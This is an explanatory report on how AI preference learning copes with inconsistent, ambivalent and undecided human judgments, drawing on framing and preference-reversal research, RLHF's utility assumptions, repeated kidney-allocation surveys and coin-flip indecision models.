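# Modelling inconsistent and ambivalent human judgments in AI systems

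## What an ambivalent judgment is and how AI systems learn preferences

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. People say which of two answers or outcomes is better, and the system learns to favour the kind they chose. This is simplest when each person has one stable ranking of the options. On hard questions, people often lack such a ranking. They change their answers, are swayed by how the question is framed, or see strong reasons on both sides. Researchers want to know how to measure such judgments, what a trained model retains of them, and how a system should handle them.

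Several of the main experiments use cases like this one. One kidney is available and two patients need it. Patient A has three dependants and patient B has none, but B has waited two years longer. Suppose four people consider this case and all answer "I can't say".

Marta has weighed the two claims and finds them exactly equal. If B had waited a month longer, she would pick B. Tom wants to know how likely each patient is to survive the operation, and will answer easily once a doctor tells him. Ines has all the facts she wants. She thinks that three dependants are a strong reason to choose A, but also that it would seriously wrong B to be passed over after such a long wait. An extra month would not settle the question for her. Karl has never thought about the matter and has no view, but answers because somebody asked.

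"Ambivalent judgment" is not a settled technical term. Here it means a judgment by someone who sees substantial reasons for and against the same option at once. Of the four people, only Ines fits this definition. Marta is indifferent, Tom lacks information and Karl has no opinion. Ambivalence also differs from disagreement between people, since a group can split evenly over the kidney without any member being ambivalent. All four show indecision, the observable response of declining to choose (or, in other cases, asking for a coin flip). Ambivalence is one possible cause of indecision, but it can also occur without it. If a form forces Ines to choose, she may tick A, and the record will not show that she was ambivalent.

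### Five preference quirks

In this report, a preference quirk is a regular way in which someone's choices depart from a single stable ranking, whether or not the departure is a mistake. Psychologists have catalogued many quirks, mostly in choices about gambles and consumer goods, and five come up repeatedly in work on AI.

The standard example of a framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three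 chance that all 600 do. Only 22% of them chose the certain option. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment did not directly show any individual changing their answer. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

People can also reverse their preferences when the options stay the same and only the form of the answer changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16, with small losses otherwise; on average the two pay almost the same. The students first chose which bet they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each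 one. Every time 127 of the 173 students had chosen the safe bet, they later put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured the explanation that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, whereas a choice has no such starting point. Indifference does not explain the reversals well, because most students never described a preference as "slight".

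A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives an example of such a pattern. One student had chosen the safe bet three times out of three, yet priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein walked him through a trade in which he bought the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred, and sold that for 401. He ended with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trade for as long as he stuck to his answers. He saw the problem at once but would not say which answer was wrong. He said that he would not be happier playing the long shot, and that a price below 400 would not be what the long shot was worth to him.

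Slovic's review of this research, *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes how the economists Grether and Plott designed a series of experiments to discredit the effect but found that it persisted. Slovic also reports that later teams eliminated it in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to avoid the effect, but few surveys resemble those conditions.

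The original finding is a clash between choosing and pricing, and Lichtenstein and Slovic grouped attractiveness ratings with choices. AI papers sometimes retell it as a clash between choosing and rating, as *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) does. The distinction matters for anyone who collects both comparisons and scores from the same people. Slovic does report a gap between choosing and a different kind of numerical answer, in a highway-safety problem. One programme saved more lives than the other at a higher cost per life, and 67% of respondents chose it. Other groups saw the problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

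A rule that looks sensible at every step can produce a preference cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described an employer who hires the more intelligent applicant unless the two IQ scores are too close to be reliable, say within three points, in which case the more experienced applicant gets the job. A similar rule could allocate kidneys. The patient who has waited longer gets the kidney, unless the waits are within a year of each other, in which case the patient with more dependants gets it. Suppose that P has waited two years and has three dependants, Q has waited three years and has two, and R has waited four years and has one. P beats Q and Q beats R on dependants, but R beats P because R has waited two years longer.

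To find such cycles in real choices, Tversky built five gambles that ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. People do not always repeat their own answers, so he counted one gamble as preferred to another only if a student chose it more than half the time over 20 trials. For every pair of neighbouring gambles, one student chose the higher payoff in at least 75% of trials, but the same student chose the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 gamble in 85% of trials. Six of the eight students in the main experiment had cycles of some kind, and for five of them a statistical test ruled out ordinary wavering as the explanation. But Tversky had picked those eight from 18 volunteers because a trial session suggested that they might cycle, and he said he was not testing whether people's preferences are transitive in general. That question is still disputed. *Transitivity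 of preferences* (2011) revisits his data along with more than 20 other studies and concludes that unambiguous evidence of cycles in individuals is lacking. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to provoke cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of answers. Both findings can be right, because lotteries designed to produce cycles don't show how often cycles occur elsewhere.

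The last two quirks are context effects, in which the choice between two options changes with what else is on offer. For example, flat A might cost 900 a month and be 40 minutes from work, while flat B costs 1,300 and is 15 minutes away. A third flat, at 950 and 45 minutes away, is worse than A on both counts but still cheaper than B. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported that adding such an option raises the share of people who choose A at B's expense, which is called the attraction effect. According to *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), the effect typically does not occur when people experience the product, for instance by tasting a drink, or when a photograph replaces even one of the numbers. A kidney case described by years waited and number of dependants is the kind of stylised description in which the effect does occur. Reading two paragraphs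 of chatbot output in full may be more like tasting a drink, so the effect may not occur there.

The compromise effect can be illustrated by replacing the useless flat with one at 1,100 and 27 minutes, which is between A and B on both counts. *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) defines the effect as the middle option being more attractive in the set of three than in either of the pairs it forms with the extremes. This need not be irrational. *Extending Compromise Models* describes one account in which shoppers are unsure how much they care about a feature but have a better idea of how their tastes compare with other people's. A shopper who thinks of herself as average can then treat the range on offer as information and pick from the middle. Other researchers consider the same behaviour a bias.

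### What a consistent ranking requires

Economic theories of choice usually assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. They are transitive if a person who prefers P to Q and Q to R also prefers P to R. When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, the preferences can be represented by a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. No utility function can represent a cycle, in which a person prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P, because P's number would have to be higher than Q's, Q's higher than R's, and R's higher than P's.

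Completeness gets less attention than transitivity, but it is the assumption that matters for Ines. Marta satisfies it, because "exactly equal" is one of the permitted answers. Tom may well satisfy it too, because he could rank any two fully described patients and only lacks part of the description. Ines neither prefers one patient nor finds them equal, so her judgment seems to have no place in a complete ranking. Philosophers disagree about what relation holds between her two options, and parity is one proposal.

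Framing effects and reversals violate a more basic principle that Slovic calls invariance, which is that a preference should not depend on how the options are described or on the method of asking. A failure of invariance can easily be mistaken for a cycle. Slovic reports an experiment he ran with Tversky and Kahneman that added a fixed sum of money to each pair of bets to check directly whether people's choices went in a circle. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. The other 90% came from the change of method, mostly because people priced the long shot too high relative to their choices.

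Slovic interprets this research as showing that people often construct their preferences. On complex or unfamiliar questions, they form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. If he is right, a better questionnaire would not always uncover a truer answer, because people may not have had a settled preference before they were asked. The kidney case seems like a good example, since few people have ever had to make that choice.

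### From comparisons to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of how a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns human preferences. Annotators, often paid workers, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every response a single score, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would choose one response over the other. In the last stage, the reward model replaces the annotators, and training adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores.

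A single score is a utility function, so the method makes the assumptions described in the previous section. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, traces the justification to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one utility function can represent preferences if they are complete, transitive and meet two further conditions. In *Lecture 8*, he says that RLHF data meets essentially none of these conditions. That is probably too strong for transitivity, because the evidence on cycles is contested, but his point that preferences depend on framing and context is better supported. Ghafouri and colleagues are more cautious. They think the usual assumptions are a reasonable approximation when one response is clearly better than the other, but become a problem for unfamiliar or value-laden questions, where some annotators may be in Karl's position.

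Suppose the four people from the opening were annotators comparing two responses, A and B, that recommended different patients. Lambert contrasts two scales they might use. An eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude, has no midpoint, so all four would have to lean towards A or B. A five-point scale includes a tie, which all four could mark, but then Marta's considered judgment that the claims are equal would look the same as Karl's shrug. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the comparisons to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response before training, which usually removes more information.

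### Predicting, showing and acting

Papers on this subject often conflate three questions, although evidence on one does little to answer the others: whether a system can predict inconsistent or ambivalent judgments, whether it makes such judgments itself, and whether it should act on them.

A model might learn that a particular surgeon picks the longer-waiting patient seven times in ten, and that the figure drops when the form lists dependants first. A large enough table of her past answers could yield the same predictions without containing any of her reasons. Accurate prediction also doesn't reveal what someone values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that perfectly predicts when this person will smoke may still be wrong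 about their values.

A language model that changes which patient it would give a kidney to when the wording changes is itself inconsistent, but it may not be able to predict people's inconsistencies. It may have absorbed the human pattern from its training text, or it may be reacting to the order of the options for reasons unrelated to the choice between patients. Even if its framing effect, averaged over many cases, were exactly the same size as the human one, that would not show which people change their minds or on which cases.

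Deciding how to act on the surgeon's seven-in-ten split is a different kind of problem. A hospital system could give the kidney to the longer-waiting patient every time, do so in 70% of cases, or hand the decision back to her. Her record is not enough to decide between these policies. The student with the two bets presents the same difficulty on a small scale. An assistant placing bets for him would have to follow either his choice or his price, and he stood by both.

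## How often people change their answer to the same dilemma

To find out whether people change their answer to a dilemma, researchers have to show them the same dilemma more than once. A surgeon who picks the longer-waiting patient seven times in ten may be consistent, because her patients differ from case to case. Surveys that collect moral judgments for AI systems almost never repeat a dilemma. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated choices between kidney patients over up to ten sessions per person.

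### Ten sessions in two weeks

The participants were members of the public who take surveys online. In each session they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. One study described each patient by four features: the decades of life a transplant would add, child dependants, drinking before the diagnosis and past serious crimes. The other used years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, obesity and the hours a patient could work afterwards. Most pairs were random, but the same six appeared in every session. Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' sides of the screen and reordered the features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They expected almost everyone to agree on three of the six pairs and to be divided on the other three.

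On the disputed pairs, participants departed from their own most common answer about 10–18% of the time on average. People varied widely, with a spread of 14 to 15 percentage points around those averages. The samples were small, with 19 people in one study and 52 in the other answering enough questions to be included. Accidental choices explain little of the inconsistency, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a similar range from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found that 8–20% of participants switched sides on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

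An instability of 18% is larger than it seems, because the measure counts departures from a person's most common answer and so cannot exceed 50%. Someone with this instability will give two different answers about 30% of the time when asked about the same dilemma twice (2 × 0.82 × 0.18).

### What people say while they decide

A record of choices doesn't show why someone switched. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee and gave their reasons for choosing between patients. Each considered three pairs of patients, two of them from the earlier experiments, where many participants had changed their answers.

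The interviewees disagreed about which features matter and how each should count. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or something similar. One saw no real difference between one dependant and two, because a child who loses a parent suffers enormously either way. Several considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each dependant and each year of waiting would not accurately describe how any of these people decided.

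Many also took shortcuts. One interviewee looked at years of life first and considered dependants only when the years were close. Tversky's imaginary employer used the same kind of rule, so this interviewee could end up in a preference cycle, although three pairs are too few to reveal one. Some counted points for each patient. Others let a single feature decide the hard cases. In one pair, patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years, while patient B had none and would gain 20. One interviewee, who spoke of being "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose B for the extra years. Another thought that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose A, who had waited longer. A third, who sounds a lot like Ines, chose A for the dependant's sake and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

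During the conversation, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had dismissed the number of hours a patient could work as irrelevant, then started to treat it as a sign of quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some of them, like Tom, wanted more information. Keswani and colleagues point out that missing information can itself produce inconsistency. A person may fill the gap with one assumption today and a different one tomorrow, and so change their answer without changing their values.

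Many interviewees said that weighting the features and adding them up came closest to what they did. They could say which features counted for more, but not by how much. If someone's weights are really that rough, they have no fixed answer to a case where the reasons nearly balance. The interviews can't show how common this is, and the reasons people give may not be their actual reasons.

### 404 people over three to five sessions

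The same research group then ran a much larger version of the repeated survey, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They started with 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart and the full series took little more than eight days, so the study could not detect changes of view that take months. The participants were again lay people judging invented cases, and doctors who allocate real kidneys may waver more or less.

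Each session again had 60 pairs. The patients now differed on up to eight features: dependants, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, drinking, violent crimes, obesity and the chance that the body rejects the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and they varied in how much the features conflicted:

- In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.
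- In two pairs, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In one of these, patient A was obese and had no dependants, while patient B had three dependants but also two convictions and a daily drink.
- In two pairs, four features favoured each patient.

For each person and each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues calculate

response stability = (times the person chose their usual patient) ÷ (times they saw the pair).

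The paper introduces this formula as the share of answers that *deviate* from the usual one, but the formula gives the share that match it. The formula is more reliable than the description because it fits the stated range of 0.5 to 1. Someone who sees a pair ten times and picks A eight times has a stability of 0.8, and so a response instability of 20%.

Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs. A person who flipped a coin every time would average about 34–38% over six to ten showings, rather than 50%, because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck. On the least stable pair, the average participant was roughly halfway between complete consistency and coin-flipping.

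People changed their answers least often on the seven-against-one pairs, even though those patients differed on all eight features. They changed them more often on the two-against-two pairs, where the patients differed on only four. So inconsistency seems to depend on conflict between the features, not on how many of them differ. Keswani and colleagues picked the six pairs from a pilot to cover a wide range of disagreement between people, so the 6–20% range is not an estimate for kidney cases in general.

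A regression linked instability to three other things:

- **Difficulty.** Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers on the non-repeated pairs and used it to score both patients in each repeated pair. The closer the scores, the harder the case. Stability fell by about 4 percentage points for each point by which the gap narrowed.
- **Number of features.** People whose choices depended on many features wavered more than people who relied on one or two. Taken at face value, the coefficient implies that someone who weighs all eight equally would be about 24 points less stable than someone who uses only one.
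- **Reaction time.** Slower answers went with less stability, but this link was weaker.

Six repeated pairs can't show whether a person's whole way of deciding has shifted, so Keswani and colleagues added a second measure, model stability. They fit a separate statistical model to a person's 60 answers in each session, ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and counted how often the predictions matched. They then corrected for chance matches. If the two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.7. A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict.

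This measure doesn't fully separate changing weights from erratic answers. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so a person with fixed weights who answers a little erratically will also get a different model each time. That may partly explain why the two kinds of stability were so closely correlated (0.65).

Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures, which gives four groups. "Unsteady" in the table therefore only means less steady than the median participant.

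| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | Steady | 147 | Relied on few features at first and on fewer later |
| Steady | Unsteady | 49 | Started with more features, then also narrowed them down |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unsteady | Unsteady | 153 | Used the most features, and the importance of each kept changing |

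The split on model stability may be flawed because the paper defines a person's overall score as a sum over consecutive sessions. Someone who attended three sessions would score lower than an equally steady person who attended five, unless the calculation corrects for the number of sessions.

### How well models predicted each group

Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on each participant's own answers and found that unsteady people were harder to predict. The network that used the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a model that always gives the same answer to a pair can't match every answer from a person who changes theirs.

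They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, but it did worse than the individual networks on every group. It also made slightly more errors on people who were steady on both measures than on people who were steady on just one. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the pooled training, because a very consistent person may follow an unusual rule that a model can learn from that person's answers but not from the pooled ones. These results are weak evidence of how well a current language model would predict the same people.

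For people who were unsteady on both measures, a network trained on one session also made more errors the longer after that session a question was asked. This trend was significant for networks trained on sessions one, three and four, but not for session two (p = 0.06). Errors rose less in the other groups.

### Is it change or noise?

People can change their answers most often on hard dilemmas even if their views stay the same. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that a person has fixed weights but answers with some randomness. When two patients' scores differ by 3, this person picks the higher-scoring patient 95% of the time, and when the scores are equal, they pick each patient half the time. Keswani and colleagues argue that response instability is not just "random noise" because it is associated with difficulty, the number of features people use and how long they deliberate.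 These associations don't establish that, since random noise alone would also produce the link with difficulty.

The difficulty measure is also partly circular. When a person's answers are erratic, the fitted weights are small, so the patients' scores are close together and nearly every case counts as hard. The feature count probably has a milder version of this problem, because random answers give small, spurious weights to features the person ignores.

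The link with reaction time is a bit more informative. People changed their slow answers more often than their quick ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they switched because they were clicking through without reading. But a person torn between two nearly equal patients might be slow too, so this is evidence against carelessness, not against noise in general.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, distinguish two kinds of noise. With response noise, the weights a person gives to different considerations are fixed, but something random disturbs the final answer. With preference noise, the weights themselves vary from question to question around a fixed centre. For example, a person might give more weight to one patient's children today and to another's long wait tomorrow. Neither kind involves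 a lasting change in the person's preferences, so two sessions a week apart should agree as well as two on consecutive days, and a model should predict next week's answers as well as tomorrow's.

The findings about time are therefore better evidence than the link with difficulty. Agreement between the session models fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. (The paper's text describes the correlation as positive, but the number and the figure caption are both negative.) The growing prediction errors support the same conclusion and are hard to explain with a constant level of noise.

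These results fit better with noise that increases because people get tired or bored. A network trained on session four had only session five left to predict, and sessions took about 22 minutes on average. Its errors rose within session five, which looks more like fatigue than moral reconsideration. Training a network on the last session and predicting the earlier ones could help separate the two explanations. If people's values had changed, errors should grow with distance in that direction too, whereas if people had only become more careless, the early answers should be relatively easy to predict.

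The gradual shift towards relying on fewer features is also evidence of real change, because constant noise would not produce a trend. The shift appeared in both groups that answered the repeated pairs consistently, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.19 between session number and the spread of importance over features. The clearest sign of systematic change therefore comes from people who seldom changed their answers. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for the shift is unclear, since people may have worked out what they care about most or may have wanted to finish sooner.

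Among people who were unsteady on both measures, the total shift in feature importance correlates at 0.74 with session number, but this correlation should not count as evidence here. The total is a running sum of squared changes, so it can never fall, and it would rise even for someone whose choices were purely noisy.

Constant noise could account for most of the 6–20%, but probably not all of it. Every repeated pair appeared twice within each session, so a sharper test would be to compare how often people contradict themselves within 22 minutes with how often they do so several days apart. If the two rates were about the same, drift could explain very little. The response stability formula doesn't separate the two kinds of repetition.

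Developers who train on comparisons usually have even less information about whether a changed answer is a mistake or a change of mind, and some methods simply assume one or the other. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat flipped preferences as corrupted data and propose a training algorithm that is more robust to them. That makes sense if the flips are mistakes, but it would also suppress a considered change of mind. Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the difference. *It's Up to Interpretation* (2026) used language models as annotators and put them in different simulated moods. The models' preferences diverged in a structured way, but standard statistics of agreement between annotators could not distinguish this from random noise. Simulated moods are not evidence about how human moods work, but the statistics would presumably have the same limitation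 with human annotators. Even if developers knew why a person's answer had changed, they would still have to decide whether a system should follow the earlier view or the later one.

### Choosing the next question

Instability also affects how researchers should collect judgments. Sixty pairs per session is a lot to ask, so some designers use active learning, in which a program picks each new pair based on the person's previous answers. One version picks the pair closest to a tie under its current model of the person's preferences. A Bayesian version picks the pair whose answer should reveal the most about those preferences. Asking about near-ties has a drawback, because people waver most on them.

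Keswani and colleagues argue that active learning relies on three assumptions: that the person's preferences are stable and unaffected by the order of the questions, that the program uses the right kind of model, and that the noise is limited. They tested each assumption on simulated people, mostly with a weighted-sum rule for choosing, and compared the two active methods with asking about random pairs.

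When response noise was high, the Bayesian method still learned faster than random questioning, but the nearest-tie method no longer did. Preference noise was more harmful, and at almost every level of it, neither method beat random questioning.

The effect of a change of mind partway through depended on the number of features. In one simulation, people dropped all features except their most important one after ten questions. With five features, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questioning again within ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because the methods were still choosing questions partly from answers that no longer reflected the person's views. These simulated changes were sudden and complete, whereas the drift in the kidney sessions was slight.

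The assumption about the right kind of model may be the most doubtful of the three. When the simulated people followed if–then rules but the program fitted a weighted sum, active learning gained little or nothing. Half of the kidney interviewees used thresholds or similar transformations. A designer could check the other two assumptions with little effort by repeating a few pairs, both within a session and on a later day.

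## Why people decline to choose, and whether language models do

The repeated surveys made people choose a patient every time. When a survey also offers a coin flip, people often take it, and developers have to decide how to interpret a flip. Work on preference modelling usually assumes that people flip when the options are about equally good, so a flip can count as half a vote for each. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested that assumption on choices between kidney patients.

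### What a coin flip means

McElfresh and colleagues showed 15 pairs of patients to paid online workers in the US. Each patient was described by age, drinking habit and number of child dependants. One group of 62 people could pick either patient or "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". Another 60 people saw the same pairs without the coin option. In every pair, both groups gave more votes to the same patient, whom the researchers call the majority patient.

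| Group | Votes for majority patient | Votes for minority patient | Coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | none |

People who could flip a coin did so for 30% of their answers. If each flip counts as half a vote for each patient, the majority patient's share in that group is (581 + 137.5) ÷ 930 = 77.3%. On that assumption, people who would have flipped should choose at random when they can't, so the majority patient's share should also be about 77.3% in the group that had to choose. It was 751 ÷ 900 = 83.4%.

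Ignoring the flips doesn't explain the forced group's answers either. Without them, the majority patient's share is 581 ÷ 655 = 88.7%, and the forced group should show the same share if would-be flippers leaned the same way as everyone else. McElfresh and colleagues reject both interpretations (p < 0.01), although their test somewhat overstates the significance because it treats a person's 15 answers as independent.

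These figures allow a rough estimate of what the people who flipped a coin would have chosen without that option. If the two groups are alike, about 776 of the 930 answers (83.4%) would have gone to the majority patient. That patient received 581 votes even with the coin available, so the other 195 would have to come from the 275 flips, or 71% of them. Many people who flipped therefore probably did lean towards one patient.

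Results varied widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. On question 10, 35 of the 62 people flipped. Counting each flip as half a vote would predict 38 of 60 votes for the majority patient in the forced group, but there were 54, so nearly everyone who flipped must have leaned the same way. On question 1, 26 people flipped (the paper's table lists 2, but the answers must add up to 62). The same method predicts 43 votes for the majority patient, and the forced group cast 38, so the people who flipped may well have had no common leaning.

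McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that resembles question 10. Two patients who need a kidney are identical, except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. They presumably notice the difference but don't think it is a good enough reason to let someone die. A system trained only on the forced choices would learn that a difference of one drink a week decides who gets the kidney.

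But this case also shows that the experiment doesn't rule out people flipping when two patients are nearly equal, because someone who sees a slight difference and has to choose will go by that difference. The experiment rules out only the idea that a flip always means an exact tie. McElfresh and colleagues treat the two ideas as one assumption.

How coin flips are counted can change the winner. In a hypothetical example, 16 people vote 10 to 6 for X when they have to choose. If they can flip a coin instead, 4 vote for X, 5 vote for Y and 7 flip. Counting each flip as half a vote for each option would make Y the winner, by 8.5 to 7.5.

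### Five models of indecision

To find out why people flip, McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations into mathematical models. Each model gives a score to the three possible answers: S₁ for choosing patient i, S₂ for choosing patient j and S₀ for flipping. It adds random noise to each score, and the person gives the answer with the highest total. The probability of answer r is then

p(r) = e^(S_r) ÷ (e^(S₀) + e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)).

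The models differ in how they calculate the scores. Below, u(i) is the utility a person assigns to patient i, the gap is the absolute difference between u(i) and u(j), and λ is a threshold that varies from person to person. S₂ is S₁ with the patients swapped.

| Model | S₁ (choose i) | S₀ (flip) | The person tends to flip when | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Min-δ | u(i) − u(j) | λ | the patients are too similar | Three drinks a week against four, otherwise identical |
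| Max-δ | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × gap − λ | the patients are very different | A young parent who hardly drinks against a childless heavy drinker of 70 |
| Min-U | u(i) | λ | neither patient seems deserving enough | Two childless heavy drinkers of 70 |
| Max-U | u(i) | 2 × the lower utility − λ | both patients seem very deserving | Two young parents who hardly drink |
| Dom | i's smallest advantage over j on any feature | λ | neither patient is better on every feature | One has two dependants, the other is 20 years younger |

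Suppose someone follows Min-δ with λ = 1, and two patients' utilities differ by 0.5. The scores are 0.5 for the higher-utility patient, −0.5 for the other patient and 1 for the coin. This person flips the coin 55% of the time, picks the higher-utility patient 33% of the time and picks the other 12% of the time. If the gap is 3, they flip the coin 12% of the time and otherwise almost always pick the higher-utility patient.

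Four of the models come from earlier theories. Min-δ is the usual assumption that people can't decide between options they can barely tell apart. Min-U reflects research on shoppers, who may buy nothing if no product appeals to them enough. Max-U is based on the finding that people often avoid choosing between two highly valued options to manage their negative emotions. (The score in the table is a bit stricter. Apart from noise, it produces a flip only if the less deserving patient clears the threshold by at least the gap between the two patients.) Dom follows Tversky and Shafir's idea that people struggle to choose when each option is better in some way.

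Max-δ has no such support, and McElfresh and colleagues included it for completeness. It might describe someone who refuses to pick the young parent because that would treat the other patient's life as worth much less.

Of the four people who couldn't decide about the kidney, Marta fits the Min-δ model and Ines is closest to the Dom model. McElfresh and colleagues associate Min-δ with parity, the relation Ruth Chang proposed, but parity is closer to Ines's case, where a small improvement to one patient wouldn't be enough for her to choose. No model covers Tom, who lacks information, or Karl, who has no view.

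The models also leave out people who object to the question. Some don't want to "play god" and would rather somebody or something else take responsibility. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, in *What's bad is easy*, distinguish difficult choices from situations so repugnant that people refuse to choose. Someone who finds it repugnant to rank patients by their drinking might flip a coin every time without hesitating over any pair.

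### Which model fits which person

The second study again had two groups, of 132 people each, one with the coin and one without. Everyone judged 40 random pairs. McElfresh and colleagues fitted each model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the other half. They excluded 26 people in the coin group who never flipped it, leaving 106.

They also fitted a small neural network, a logit model of the kind common in preference learning, and a model that answers at random. The table's last column shows the typical probability that a model gave to the person's actual answer, converted from the paper's median log-likelihoods. Guessing evenly among three answers would give 33%.

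| Model | People it predicted best | Typical probability of the actual answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 30 | 32% |
| Min-δ | 29 | 43% |
| Max-U | 22 | 44% |
| Max-δ | 11 | 41% |
| Min-U | 8 | 41% |
| Standard logit | 5 | 41% |
| Random answers | 1 | 33% |
| Dom | 0 | 39% |

No model was best for everyone. Min-δ was best for 27% of people, so the usual assumption about similar options may be enough for many of them. For others, flipping seems to depend on how deserving both patients are. But the models' typical scores are close together and each test used only 20 answers, so many people would probably get a different best model from another set of 20. The table is better evidence that the usual assumption isn't enough for everyone than of how many people flip for each reason.

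Dom's failure is surprising, because Keswani and colleagues found that people change their answers most often when the features conflict. But Dom also predicts which patient someone picks using only the feature where a patient compares worst. It would fit badly for anyone who weighs all the features, even if conflict is what makes them change their answers. A model that combined ordinary weighing with a separate measure of conflict would be a fairer test of Ines's kind of indecision.

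The neural network was the best model for more people than any other, but its typical score was worse than guessing. On the 20 answers it was trained on, it gave the actual answer a typical probability of 96%, so it had overfitted, meaning it had learned chance patterns in those answers as if they were rules. With answers pooled from 100 people, the network predicted better than every other model. McElfresh and colleagues point out that it still wouldn't explain why anyone is indecisive.

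Their claim that their indecision models also describe forced choices better than the standard logit is less convincing. They assume that someone who wants to flip but can't will either think again until they settle on a patient or pick one at random. If people always think again, the threshold λ drops out of the formula. Min-δ and Max-δ then make identical predictions, and Min-U and Max-U become the standard logit.

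The results for the forced group look just like that. Min-δ and Max-δ have the same median score, and Min-U, Max-U and the logit have lower medians that are nearly equal. The gap between these two sets of models may come from the fitting procedure, which kept every feature's weight between −1 and 1. Within those limits, a score of u(i) − u(j) allows preferences twice as strong as a score of u(i). So we can probably learn very little from forced choices about who would rather have flipped, or why.

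### Language models with a coin

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models the coin-flip option. The 2026 revision covers nine models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model went through 14 of the kidney pairs 60 times, with its earlier answers left in the chat. The human answers came from the earlier survey by McElfresh and colleagues.

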